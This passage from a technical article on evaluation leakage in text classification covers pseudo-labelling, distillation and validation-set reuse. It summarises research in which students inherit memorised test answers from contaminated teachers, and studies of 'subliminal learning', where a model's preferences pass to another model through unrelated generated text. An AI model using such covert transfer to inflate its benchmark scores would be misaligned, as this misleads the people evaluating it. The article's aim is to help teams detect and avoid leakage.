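Self-training can go wrong even without a leak. If the teacher is confident about 10,000 messages and 5% of those labels are wrong, the student trains on 500 wrong labels alongside 800 human ones. The next teacher repeats some of these mistakes and adds its own, and Karisani notes that the boundaries between classes drift as errors build up. The confidence threshold filters out only some of the errors, because neural networks are often very confident when wrong. Karisani's own method trains two classifiers on different samples of the data and gives preference to texts that both confidently label the same way.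 It also trains on the newest and noisiest pseudo-labels first and on the human labels last.

A team normally notices drift when the validation score falls. But if the teacher has learned from the validation labels, the score can stay high while the model gets worse on new messages.

### Teachers that have learned from validation labels

With a fixed validation set, the team avoids this leak by training every teacher only on the 800 training messages. The leak is easier to miss in cross-validation. Suppose the team splits its 1,000 labelled messages into five folds and trains five models, each on four folds. To get the best pseudo-labels, it averages the five models' probabilities for every message in the pool. It then trains a student on folds 2 to 5 plus the pseudo-labelled pool, and scores it on fold 1. The student's training file contains nothing from fold 1, but four of the five teachers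 trained on fold 1's labels.

Suppose also that all the labelled messages about parcel lockers are in fold 1 and are complaints. For a pool message about a locker, the teacher that did not train on fold 1 gives a 40% probability of a complaint, and the other four give 80% each. The average is 72%, so the message enters the student's training data as a complaint. The student learns to associate lockers with complaints and classifies the locker messages in fold 1 correctly.

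The pseudo-label may well be right and may improve the student. The score still overestimates the student's performance in real use, because there no teacher will have trained on the labels of the messages the student has to classify.

NVIDIA's team on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, avoids this leak by keeping five sets of pseudo-labels, one for each fold. The student scored on fold 1 gets pseudo-labels only from the teacher that did not train on fold 1. In NVIDIA's version, the held-out fold also includes a fifth of the pool with its pseudo-labels, but it is safer to score the student only on human-labelled messages.

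Separate pseudo-labels need no extra training, since the team trains five teachers and five students either way. The costs are:

- **Storage:** the team stores 250,000 pseudo-labels instead of 50,000.
- **Label quality:** each student learns from one teacher instead of an average of five, so its pseudo-labels will usually be noisier. Training five teachers for each fold would restore the averaging, but that takes 25 teachers.
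- **Further rounds:** the folds have to stay separate throughout, so a student scored on fold 1 can become a teacher only for the next student scored on fold 1. Each round adds at least five models.

NVIDIA's *The Kaggle Grandmasters Playbook* gives the same rule for tabular data. It warns that several rounds of pseudo-labelling can take days on a CPU and recommends GPUs, which NVIDIA sells.

If the teacher is a language model with labelled messages in its prompt, the messages used for each fold have to come from the other four folds. The model therefore has to label the pool five times, which takes 250,000 requests instead of 50,000. If the prompt contains no labelled messages and the model has not memorised the dataset, one set of pseudo-labels is enough for all the folds.

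After the evaluation, the team can train a final teacher on all 1,000 messages and use its pseudo-labels to train the model for deployment. The team then has to report the cross-validation score as its estimate of that model's performance, because it has no unused labelled messages left to test the model on.

Each pseudo-labelled row should include an identifier for its teacher, and the team should save a list of the messages each teacher trained on. A script can then check these rules by comparing that list with the evaluation identifiers, as it does for the sources of augmented variants. In later rounds of pseudo-labelling, the script must also check the earlier teachers' lists.

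### Using a teacher to clean or evaluate data

NVIDIA also suggests computing pseudo-labels for examples that already have human labels and removing the examples where the two labels disagree. This check is unreliable if the model trained on the same examples. Cleanlab's *Computing Out-of-Sample Predicted Probabilities with Cross-Validation*, a documentation page for software that finds label errors, warns that a model is often far too confident about examples it trained on. It recommends cross-validation, in which each example's prediction comes from a model that did not train on it.

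Cleanlab's instructions are to run cross-validation on the whole dataset. A team with a frozen validation set should run it only on the 800 training messages. If the team uses all 1,000, its choice of which training messages to keep will depend partly on models trained on validation labels.

Pseudo-labels can also stand in for evaluation labels when a team has none from the setting where it will use the model. Weill and Wang (2026), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, study this for a family of statistical models, not for text. They randomly split the labelled data in half, train candidate models on one half, and train a separate model on the other half to label data from the new setting. They then pick the candidate that best fits these pseudo-labels. If the candidates and the labelling model trained on the same examples, a candidate could look good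 because it shared the labelling model's errors. The split leaves each model with half the labelled data, and the method assumes that inputs and labels are related in the same way in the original and new settings.

### The Data Laundering experiment

In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) trained teacher models on test questions to see how much their student models would learn about the answers. Their main test was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. A small two-layer BERT trained on the test questions scored 95.5%.

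A second two-layer BERT, the student, then learned to reproduce this teacher's scores for the answer options of 20,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions. This method is called distillation. The student never trained on a GPQA question, but it scored 73.9% on GPQA, averaged over three runs. The same model scored 25.8%, about chance, when it trained on the medical questions with their true answers instead.

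The teacher's scores are soft labels, which give a value for every option, whereas a hard label names only the chosen option. The student that scored 73.9% learned from soft labels alone. In other runs, the training objective combined the soft labels with the true answers to the medical questions, in different proportions.

| Weight of the teacher's scores | Weight of the true answers | Accuracy on GPQA |
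|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 100% | 25.8% |
| **10%** | 90% | 48.5% |
| **50%** | 50% | 68.2% |
| **100%** | 0% | 74.7% |

These are single runs, but the trend is clear, and even a small weight on the teacher's scores nearly doubled accuracy. The student reached 49.0% with only 500 medical questions. It still reached 50.0% on GPQA when the researchers replaced every answer option with the same string of the letter "a". It can't have learned much medicine from such questions, so it was probably copying the way the teacher computes its scores. After five generations, with each student becoming the next teacher, accuracy was still 72.2% with soft labels alone, but it fell to 54.0% when true answers had a weight of 40%.

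Mansurov and colleagues found 47 pairs of medical (MedMCQA) and test (GPQA) questions that were fairly similar in meaning, but only two such pairs for RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The student distilled on RACE still scored 69.2% on GPQA, so similar questions explain little of the effect.

This can happen by accident if a team downloads a ready-made classifier as a teacher without knowing that its training data included the test set. However, the size of the effect depends on conditions that are rare in ordinary pseudo-labelling. The teacher had memorised almost the whole test set, and its student had the same architecture and learned from soft labels. When the teacher had twelve layers instead of two, the two-layer student reached 59.4%, although some training settings also differed. The student also started at chance level, which left a lot of room for inflation. A complaint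 classifier that already gets 85% of messages right could gain at most 15 points.

### Soft labels and hard labels

Soft labels can reveal what a teacher has memorised about examples that the student never trains on. In two-class logistic regression, the teacher computes a weighted sum of the input values and converts it to a probability. Each soft label gives one equation for the weights, so with 1,600 input values, the student can usually solve for all 1,600 weights from 1,600 soft labels. It will then give the teacher's answer for every possible input. A hard label shows only whether the sum is above or below zero.

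In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained small neural networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained a teacher on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums and stopped after it had memorised them but before it had learned the general rule. They then trained students on the teacher's soft labels for some of the 3,830 sums. A student given enough of these labels got all the rest of the 3,830 sums right, but did badly on sums the teacher had not memorised.

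The result depended on temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the soft labels spread probability over the possible answers. At a high temperature, the soft labels contain a lot of information about the unlikely answers, and the student recovered the memorised sums. At a low temperature, they are almost hard labels, and the student's performance no longer depended on the teacher.

Hard pseudo-labels therefore give better protection against this kind of transfer, but they don't prevent the leak in the locker example. There the student learned from an ordinary label on a similar message, which works just as well with hard labels. NVIDIA recommends soft pseudo-labels because they carry more information and reduce noise, which is reasonable advice if the teacher has never trained on evaluation data.

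### What language models pass on through unrelated text

A language model used as a teacher often writes text for the student to imitate. Several studies from 2026 test whether this text carries information unrelated to its apparent content, a phenomenon known as subliminal learning.

The most relevant study is *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the GPQA experiment. The researchers fine-tuned some teachers on GPQA questions, including the test questions, and others on the training questions of ARC-Challenge, a school science test. The teachers then wrote number sequences or answers to general instructions, and students trained on these outputs. For one student, Qwen3-0.6B, the researchers also used a teacher that had not trained on either benchmark.

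| Test | Teacher's output | Before training | After clean teacher | After benchmark-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA** | Number sequences | 26.3% | 28.3% | 29.8% |
| | Written answers | 26.3% | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| **ARC-Challenge** | Number sequences | 50.0% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| | Written answers | 50.0% | 49.2% | 57.3% |

On GPQA, the benchmark-trained teacher's advantage over the clean one was 1.5 points when their output was numbers and 5 points when it was written answers. These gaps are three and ten questions out of 198, so chance could explain much of them. All four students in the study improved on GPQA with both kinds of output, which makes pure luck less likely, but only one had a clean teacher for comparison.

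The advantage was larger on ARC-Challenge, at 8 to 9 points, even though the teacher had trained only on the training questions. A benchmark-trained teacher can evidently pass on general skill at a task without having memorised test answers. Comparing such a teacher with a clean one therefore isolates leakage only if both have learned the task equally well.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found a much larger transfer of skill. They trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, removing anything about counting or spelling. A student trained on these answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters, and to 59.8% when they trained only part of each model's weights. A control student, trained on answers from the original model, scored 26.6%.

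In a harder task, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. The student learned nothing useful about those outputs from the teacher's text alone, but when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next word, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in them. The probabilities, like soft labels, contained information that is lost when only the chosen word or hard label is kept.

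### Whether teacher and student need the same starting weights

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the original study of subliminal learning suggested that it might require a teacher and student with the same starting weights. They tested this with small language models. Teachers that preferred some animal wrote number sequences, and students trained on these sequences. The table shows how many students then favoured the animal more than every control student did, and how much the animal's probability typically rose among them.

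| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among these |
|---|---|---|
| **Same model** | 97% | 35.3 points |
| **Same starting weights, different data order** | 47% | 6.0 |
| **Different starting weights, same data order** | 16% | 1.9 |
| **Different starting weights and data order** | 19% | 0.8 |
| **Different architecture** | 14% | 2.5 |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, but transfer is far stronger when teacher and student come from the same model. Results for larger models are consistent with this. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer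 between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

Some researchers doubt that the effect is robust. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but not when they trained all the model's weights. It also usually weakened or vanished when the instructions at the start of the prompt changed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did find transfer after training all the weights, but in a much smaller model.

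Most of this research is about preferences for animals, which are much simpler than a set of memorised validation labels, so hidden transfer of those labels may be weak. Relying on that would be risky, because teacher and student classifiers often start from the same pre-trained model, such as BERT. Giving the student a different base model would probably reduce hidden transfer, but it would not stop leaks through similar messages. Keeping evaluation data away from the teacher prevents both problems.

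### Evaluation texts in the unlabelled pool

The unlabelled pool often comes from the same archive as the labelled messages. If the team labelled 1,000 of last year's messages and set aside 200 of them for validation, an export of all that year's messages will include those 200. The consequences depend on whether the teacher trained on the validation messages' labels.

| | Pool without validation messages | Pool with validation messages |
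|---|---|---|
| **Teacher trained without validation labels** | No leak by these routes | The student trains on the validation texts with the teacher's guesses |
| **Teacher trained with validation labels** | Labels leak through similar messages | The student trains on the validation texts with nearly correct labels |

The bottom-right case is close to training on the validation set. A model is usually correct and very confident on its own training examples, so the validation messages will easily pass the threshold.

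A clean teacher's pseudo-labels for the validation set can raise or lower the student's validation score. Suppose the teacher classifies 160 of the 200 validation messages correctly, and a student that never trained on these messages would classify 168 correctly. If the student instead trains on all 200 pseudo-labels and memorises them, it will repeat the teacher's answers and get only 160 right, so its score falls by four points, from 84% to 80%. If the teacher had trained on the validation labels and got 196 right, the same student would score 98%, which is inflated by 14 points.

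Students don't usually memorise all their pseudo-labels. In *LIME* (Park and Lee, 2022), the teacher was an off-the-shelf language model that judged whether a sentence such as "The text is about sports" followed from a text. The student trained on the test texts that the teacher had labelled with at least 50% confidence, then classified all the test texts. Its macro F1 was 12 points above the teacher's on 20 Newsgroups, 7 on AG News, 13 on a set of Wikipedia topics and 0.4 on restaurant reviews. The student must have corrected many of the teacher's mistakes, although some of the gain may come from the texts left out of training.

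### The dispute over transductive evaluation

When a student trains on the test texts with pseudo-labels from a clean teacher, scoring it on those same texts is transductive evaluation, because the method has used the test texts but not their labels. The resulting score is fair for a closed archive but misleading as an estimate of performance on future messages.

Transductive evaluation is normal in research on weakly supervised text classification, where class names are the only supervision. Park and Lee describe access to the whole test set as a distinctive feature of the task, and most earlier methods also begin by pseudo-labelling the test texts. The scores allow a fair comparison between methods that follow this convention, but are less suitable for comparison with an ordinary classifier that has had no earlier access to the test texts.

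The disagreement over using unlabelled test data extends beyond pseudo-labelling. Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, quotes both sides. The organisers of RAFT, a benchmark for classification with 50 labelled examples per task, encourage participants to pretrain on the unlabelled test texts. In a standard statistics textbook, Hastie and colleagues also accept using all the data to select input variables before cross-validation, as long as the selection ignores the labels. Gururangan and colleagues, however, set aside a record score on IMDB film reviews because its word vectors had been trained on the test set.

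Competition hosts on DrivenData have made opposite decisions about pseudo-labelling. In *Pseudo labeling*, ngcferreira asked whether participants could train on their model's predictions for the test set. The host said no, because they should treat the test set as "unseen" new data, but allowed pseudo-labelling of other data. Another participant replied that their team had been doing it for a month. When maksimovka asked about a different competition in *Pseudo labeling allowance*, the host first pointed to a default rule that participants must process each test item independently, but the sponsor then allowed pseudo-labelling.

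Both rulings can be reasonable because sponsors may want different things. A sponsor with a fixed collection to classify benefits from a method that adapts to that collection. A participant in the forum thread *Pseudo Labeling in Keras* objects that organisers usually want a model that works in the real world, where new data come without pseudo-labels. The sponsor could retrain the winning model on later data, but the competition score would not measure how well that works.

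The question to ngcferreira's host also involved a second leak. The plan was to use predictions from the best submission so far as pseudo-labels, but the competition had identified that submission by scoring entries against the test labels. Choosing the teacher model this way uses the test labels indirectly, so the method no longer fits the definition of transductive evaluation.

### How much unlabelled test texts raise the score

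Dubey measured the effect of pretraining on test texts in 25 text-classification tasks. In each run, he drew a small labelled training set, a test set and an extra set of unlabelled texts the same size as the test set. He trained one copy of a language model further on the extra texts and another on the test texts without their labels. He then trained both copies on the same labelled examples and used them to classify the test set. The difference in their accuracy measures the advantage of pretraining on the test texts instead of other texts of the same kind. The table gives the range of average differences across test sets of 50 to 500 texts.

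| Model | Labelled examples | Gain from extra texts | Further gain from test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT** | 50 | 3.5 to 4.1 points | −0.4 to +0.5 points |
| | 100 | 4.1 to 6.2 | −0.4 to +0.3 |
| **GPT-2** | 50 | 3.8 to 4.6 | −0.1 to +0.2 |
| | 100 | 2.2 to 6.3 | −0.2 to 0.0 |

Further pretraining clearly helped, but using texts from the test set instead of other texts made no consistent difference. The bias averaged over all settings was positive in 12 tasks and negative in 13, and always smaller than one point. Dubey also found no bias when he used Mistral 7B, a larger model that classified texts from instructions alone, or when he deliberately trained GPT-2 for too long on the unlabelled texts.

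These results are good evidence that this kind of pretraining on unlabelled test texts does little harm. The question remains open for pseudo-labelling, which also attaches a guessed class to each test text. Dubey did not test it, and there seems to be no comparable experiment. Dubey also cites Moscovich and Rosset, who found in work on tabular data that preparing data without using labels can bias scores in either direction.

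A team could adapt Dubey's design by training one student with the validation messages in the pool and another with the same number of fresh messages in their place. It would have to repeat this with many random splits, because when Dubey reanalysed his data with only one split per task, he found an apparent bias in one direction or the other almost half the time.

The gain from extra texts also matters when comparing methods. A method that pretrains on a benchmark's unlabelled texts may lead one that doesn't by four points, even without a bias from the test texts. Dubey warns that this lead may not carry over to real use if pretraining helps only on texts like those in the benchmark.

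### Matching the pool to real use

If the classifier will be used on future messages, the team should remove all evaluation messages and their near-copies from the pool before the teacher labels it. The pool should also follow the same split as the labelled data. If that split is by customer, the pool should contain no other messages from customers in the evaluation data. If the split is by time, the pool should end before the evaluation period begins. Otherwise the student can learn about a new product from pool messages written weeks after the validation messages that mention it.

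For a closed archive, the team can leave the evaluation texts in the pool, as long as it doesn't use their labels to train the teacher. To keep a student from training on its own test texts, the team can divide the pool into four parts, train a student on the pseudo-labels of three and use it to predict the fourth, then repeat this for the other parts. Each prediction then comes from a model that did not train on a pseudo-label for that text.

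Some systems can train on the messages they will classify, but only one batch at a time. If 500 messages arrive each week and nobody needs the results before Friday, the team can pseudo-label the week's messages, retrain the student on them and then classify them. A fair evaluation would follow the same schedule on past weeks, using about 500 messages at a time. Giving the student a whole year of test messages at once would overstate how much it can learn from a single week.

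## Choosing models and augmentation settings on a fixed validation set

A team's validation score can be too high even if the team keeps every evaluation text away from its augmentation scripts, generators and teachers. This happens because the team uses the score to make choices, and each choice favours options that happen to suit the messages in the validation set. The table lists the choices that teams usually make this way when they enlarge a training set.

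| Choice | Example options |
|---|---|
| **Type of augmentation** | Word swap, back-translation or generated text |
| **Amount of augmentation** | 1, 2, 4 or 8 variants per original |
| **Confidence threshold for pseudo-labels** | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99 |
| **Random seed** | Three runs of each setting, with different random starting values |
| **Stopping point** | After any of ten passes through the training data |
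| **New examples to write** | Whatever the validation errors suggest |

The first three rows give 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 settings. With three seeds each, the team trains 180 times, and if it scores the model after each of 10 passes, it has 1,800 models to pick from. The last row has no fixed number of options, since the team can think of new ones each time it reads the errors.

### How much the best score owes to luck

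A model's validation score depends partly on which messages are in the set. If the model's true accuracy is p and the set has n messages, the standard error of the score is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With an accuracy of 80% and 500 messages, the standard error is 1.8 points. Suppose a team compares 20 augmentation settings that all produce models with a true accuracy of exactly 80%. Some will score above 80% by luck, and the team will pick the highest. If the models' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the chosen model looks about 3.3 points better than it is. This difference is the selection effect. The table gives its size in points for other numbers of settings and messages.

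| Settings compared | 200 messages | 500 messages | 5,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 3.3 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| **20** | 5.3 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| **100** | 7.1 | 4.5 | 1.4 |

The effect grows slowly with the number of settings. With 500 messages, trying 100 settings instead of 20 adds only about one point. With 5,000 messages, the effect is about a third as large.

In practice the errors are correlated, because the team scores every setting on the same messages and the models have learned from mostly the same data. An unusually hard validation set lowers all 20 scores together, so it doesn't help any setting win. Only messages that some models get right and others get wrong can affect which setting wins. If two models with 80% accuracy made independent errors, exactly one of them would be right on 32% of the messages. If the real figure is 8%, the selection effect is half as large as it would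 be with independent errors, or about 1.7 points with 500 messages.

Luck inflates the winning score most when all the settings are equally good. If one setting really is better, it wins partly on merit and its score contains less luck. Picking the winner is reasonable either way, but the team shouldn't report 83.3% as its accuracy on new messages. It also shouldn't compare the best of 20 augmented models with a single model trained without augmentation, because the augmented one would probably win even if augmentation had no effect.

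### Choices that build on earlier results

This calculation assumes that the team fixed its 20 settings in advance. More often, a team chooses new settings after seeing earlier results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman et al., 2015) shows that such adaptive choices can distort a score much more.

One simulation used 10,000 training items and 10,000 held-out items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst picked attributes that correlated with the label in the training data and kept those with a similar correlation in the held-out data. A classifier that combined 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on both sets.

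The standard error here is half a percentage point, so the best of 10,000 independent, useless classifiers would score only about 52%. The classifier did much better because it combined 500 attributes, each of which correlated slightly with the held-out labels by chance.

The same can happen with augmentation, for example if a team generates 300 small batches of complaints and keeps each batch only if adding it raises the validation score. Luck contributes little to any one decision, but the final training set contains every batch that happened to suit the validation messages.

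### Getting a score that selection has not affected

The simplest remedy is for the team to score its model once on a separate test set, after making all its choices. The score will still be imprecise. With 500 test messages and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way. But the score won't be biased upward unless the team then changes the model and scores it on the same test set again.

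If there are too few labels for a separate test set, the team can use nested cross-validation. With 20 settings and five folds at both levels, this takes 500 training runs to choose the settings and five more to train the chosen setting in each outer fold. A program has to make every choice, because a person who has read the errors in one fold could be influenced by them in the next. Ordinary cross-validation is not enough. Dwork and colleagues point out that it would not have prevented the false result in their simulation, because they would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and to check the final classifier.

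A team can also limit how often it looks at the validation score. For example, it could compare all 60 settings by cross-validation on the training messages and score only the best five on the validation set. It should log every validation score it looks at, including those of abandoned settings, so that readers can judge how much selection took place.

Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, a program that stands between the team and the held-out data. Their main version, Thresholdout, works as follows:

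1. The team submits a model, and the program computes its scores on the training and held-out data.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, the program returns the training score.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. As long as the training score is close to the held-out score, the team learns almost nothing about the held-out data beyond that fact. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result, although its answers could be off by up to four points. When 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

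The method reduces overfitting by limiting how much feedback the team gets from the held-out data. If a team asks 100 yes-or-no questions about that data, there are 2^100 possible sequences of answers, and each could lead to a different final model. If the program stops after the third "yes", there are only about 167,000 sequences, so it is much less likely that one of them leads to a model that fits the held-out data by chance.

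Thresholdout is difficult to use with small text datasets. A fine-tuned classifier often gets nearly all its training messages right, so its training score may be 20 points above its held-out score. Every query would then use up some of the budget. A team could instead replace the training score with a cross-validated score on the training messages, because the guarantee also holds for other estimates.

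The amount of data required is a bigger problem. Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 4.5 million held-out items to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the answers for 20 models are within five points of the truth, even with a budget of one. They did not intend these values for direct use, and their own simulation used less strict ones. A team with a few hundred messages can still follow the principle, for example by having a colleague hold the labels and say only whether a new setting beats the current one by at least two points.

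### How large the validation set should be

More validation messages reduce the selection effect, but the team could have trained on them instead. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, objected to how image researchers handled this trade-off. In many papers on learning from unlabelled data, researchers used SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with only 1,000 training labels but about 7,000 validation labels. They therefore tuned their methods with far more labels than their stated setting allowed. A real team with 8,000 labels would train on most of them.

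Oliver and colleagues calculate that a validation set needs nearly 20,000 items for 95% confidence that a model's measured accuracy is within one percentage point of the true value. Their formula holds for any accuracy. For a model with 80% accuracy, the usual normal approximation gives about 6,100 items, which is still more than most small projects have.

Choosing between models requires less precision, because their scores on the same items tend to rise and fall together. To test whether this makes small validation sets adequate for comparing models, the researchers drew ten validation sets of each size and measured how much the difference between two methods varied. With 1,000 images they could tell some of the methods apart, but with 100 they could not. The five methods had test error rates between 5.4% and 7.6%, so choosing the wrong one would have raised the error rate by at most about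 two points. A small validation set is therefore less of a problem for a team that wants a good model than for a researcher who wants to show which method is best.

*Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) argues that tuning on a validation set of realistic size is viable, contrary to Oliver and colleagues' warning that extensive tuning on a small validation set "may be somewhat futile".

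*DMT* (2020), another image study, used 200 validation images instead of the usual 5,000, so one image changed accuracy by half a point. To get more information from each image when comparing similar settings, it scored each correct answer by the probability the model gave the correct class, instead of counting it as 1. This separates models with equal accuracy, but it also rewards overconfidence. A model that gets 160 of 200 messages right with 95% confidence would score 76%, while one that gets 165 right with 85% confidence would score 70%. Pseudo-labelling can make a model more confident without making it more accurate, so this measure could favour the wrong setting.

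### Selecting on labelled texts or training on them

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) studied weak supervision for text, in which simple rules such as keyword lists assign the pseudo-labels. Methods for learning from these labels usually need some human-labelled texts to choose settings and decide when to stop training. In most cases, the benefit of adding more human-labelled texts levelled off at about 30 per class. Benchmarks with thousands of validation texts therefore provide many more than are needed for these choices.

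Zhu and colleagues then trained on the human-labelled texts instead. They fixed all the settings in advance and trained for 6,000 steps, so they needed no validation data. They compared this with COSINE, one of the best weak-supervision methods, which trained on thousands of rule-labelled texts and used the human-labelled ones only for selection. COSINE did better with fewer than five human-labelled texts per class. With ten per class, LoRA fine-tuning on the human-labelled texts alone beat COSINE on three of the four text-classification datasets.

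Using the texts for both purposes brought little further benefit once there were enough of them. On six of eight datasets, training on the rules' labels and then on 50 human-labelled texts per class was less than 1% better than training on the human-labelled texts alone.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) reply in *Stronger Than You Think* that these datasets are too easy. They measured how many human labels a model trained on them alone needs to match weak supervision, including weakly supervised models that are trained further on the same labels. This number was below 200 on four of six existing datasets, but above 1,000 on two harder ones, which contain banking queries in 77 classes and product reviews in 31.

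The two studies' results differ less than these totals suggest. With 77 classes, 1,000 labels come to only about 13 per class. On the third new dataset, which contains clauses from terms of service, training on all 200 available labels was not enough to catch up. More than 90% of that dataset belongs to one class, so the other eight classes probably had only two or three examples each. Both the number of classes and the size of the rarest one matter when a team decides how many texts to label.

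Pseudo-labels are a poor substitute for human labels in the validation set. Zhu and colleagues found that settings chosen on validation data labelled by rules were no better than settings chosen at random. A model that repeats the rules' mistakes scores well on such data.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Validation Labels Do You Need?*, tested choosing models on a validation set that people label only in part. A group of candidate models votes on the label of each validation text, people label the texts on which the vote is least certain, and the researchers rank the models on the combined labels. On AG News, for classifiers trained on 40 labels, using the models' votes alone gave test accuracy 5.4 points lower than choosing on a fully human-labelled set. The gap fell to 0.2 points when people labelled the most uncertain 20% of texts, but was still 5.3 points when they labelled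 a random 20%.

On Yelp reviews, the loss was 14.3 points without human labels and hardly changed when people labelled 20% of the texts, whichever texts they chose. It fell below one point only when they labelled half. A team can't tell in advance whether its own data will behave this way. The combined labels are suitable only for ranking models, since most of them are model predictions.

### The cost of holding back ten texts

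Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024), in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, report a much larger benefit from training on validation data. They fine-tuned BERT on five text-classification datasets and used the validation data in four ways. The table shows the average scores, measured as accuracy for two-class datasets and macro F1 for the others.

| Training data | No validation data available | All of it used for training | 10 texts held back | 250 texts held back |
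|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Originals only** | 47.9 | 75.8 | 64.6 | 64.7 |
| **With exact copies** | 49.6 | 78.6 | 66.3 | 65.8 |
| **With word changes** | 49.1 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| **With more real texts** | 68.8 | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.9 |

The scores in the first column are low because those models trained on only a small starting set. The models in the other columns also trained on several hundred texts from the validation sets, which had 460 to 872 texts each.

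Holding back ten texts lowered the score from 75.8 to 64.6. Ten missing training examples can't explain a loss of 11 points, especially since holding back another 240 made no difference. When the researchers held back ten texts and then doubled the remaining set by adding real, human-labelled texts, the model scored 69.4, which is still below 75.8 even though it had almost twice as much training data.

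The stopping rule is a more likely cause. When all the validation data went into training, the researchers stopped after a random number of passes between four and eight. In their main experiments, they used the validation set to decide when to stop, ending training after 50 passes without improvement. The runs with texts held back probably followed this rule too. Piedboeuf and Langlais suggest that these models overfitted.

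Other results make this explanation less certain. Zhu and colleagues deliberately trained a different model for far longer than necessary and found that it did no harm. A poor choice of stopping point could also play a part, since accuracy on a validation set of ten texts moves in steps of ten points, and many training passes will tie. But if so, validating on 250 texts should have worked much better than validating on ten, unless losing 240 training texts cancelled the improvement. Training on the same texts with both stopping rules would settle the question. Until someone does this, the 11 points are not a measure of the accuracy lost by setting aside a validation set.

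A team can avoid most of this trade-off by using the validation set to choose the settings and the number of passes, then retraining with those choices on the training and validation messages together. This isn't leakage as long as nobody reports a validation score for the retrained model. Only the test set can show how good that model is. The team should also keep the version that did not train on the validation messages, to compare with later models.

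### Training on variants and validating on their originals

When labels are very scarce, a team may want to use every original example for both training and validation. Kim, Woo and colleagues (2022) tested this in *ALP* on four text-classification datasets, with ten labelled texts per class and grammar-based augmentation. The table shows average test accuracy for some of their designs.

| Design | Training texts per class | Validation texts per class | Test accuracy |
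|---|---|---|---|
| **Split, no augmentation** | 5 originals | 5 other originals | 58.7% |
| **Split, then augment** | 200 variants of 5 originals | 5 other originals | 66.5% |
| **Train and validate on the same texts** | 10 originals | The same 10 | 62.3% |
| **Train on variants, validate on their originals** | 200 variants of 10 originals | The 10 originals | 72.4% |
| **Train and validate on variants** | 200 variants of 10 originals | The same 200 variants | 67.2% |

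Training on variants and validating on the original texts they were made from gave the best result, about six points above the usual split. The test texts were not used in training, so the gain is not inflated. It ranged from 0.2 points on SST-2 to 15.5 on IMDB.

It probably came from having twice as many originals to augment. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained on variants of ten originals per class and validated on ten others, and test accuracy was 72.8%. Separate validation texts therefore made almost no difference when the number of originals augmented for training was the same.

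This design can reveal obvious failures. If the program's changes turn positive reviews into negative ones, a model trained on the variants will misclassify the originals. But the design is a poor guide to how much to alter the texts, because it favours variants that stay close to their originals. Unaltered copies would get the best validation score, since a model could memorise them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap may make it harder to select models that generalise.

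The validation score from this design is not a valid estimate of performance on new messages, because every validation text has about 20 variants in the training data. Cross-validation with augmentation only in the training folds is a cleaner way to use every label for both training and validation. The team can then use the best settings to train a final model on variants of all the originals. Cross-validation takes several times as much training, but this is usually practical with ten texts per class.

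### Baselines with too little tuning

The measured benefit of augmentation can be too large even when no information has leaked. Suppose a classifier trained without augmentation scores 76% on the test set because the team stopped training too early, and would have scored 80% with enough training. If the augmented classifier also scores 80%, both scores are accurate, but the four-point gain comes from the undertrained baseline. A fresh test set would remove a selection effect, but it would still show the four-point gain.

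Piedboeuf and Langlais retrained BERT without augmentation, but for longer and with a better learning rate. It scored 66.8 on voice commands, compared with a published baseline of 48.6, and 91.6 on questions, compared with 79.4. These improvements were generally larger than the gains that the earlier papers had attributed to augmentation.

As a control, they also added exact copies of the training texts instead of variants. Copies contain no new information but increase the number of training steps. When all the validation data went into training, word changes appeared to raise the average score by 2.0 points, but copies raised it by 2.8. With careful tuning on small training sets, the older methods of altering texts performed about as well as copying.

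Texts generated by GPT-3.5 did better, raising the average score from 51.1 to 60.7 with ten original texts and three examples in the prompt. However, GPT-3.5's training data may have included the benchmarks. On SST-2, generated reviews gave 87.7% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for additional real reviews, which is surprising if generated text only imitates real text. Generated reviews may also express opinions more clearly, and with 20 original texts the real reviews again gave higher accuracy.

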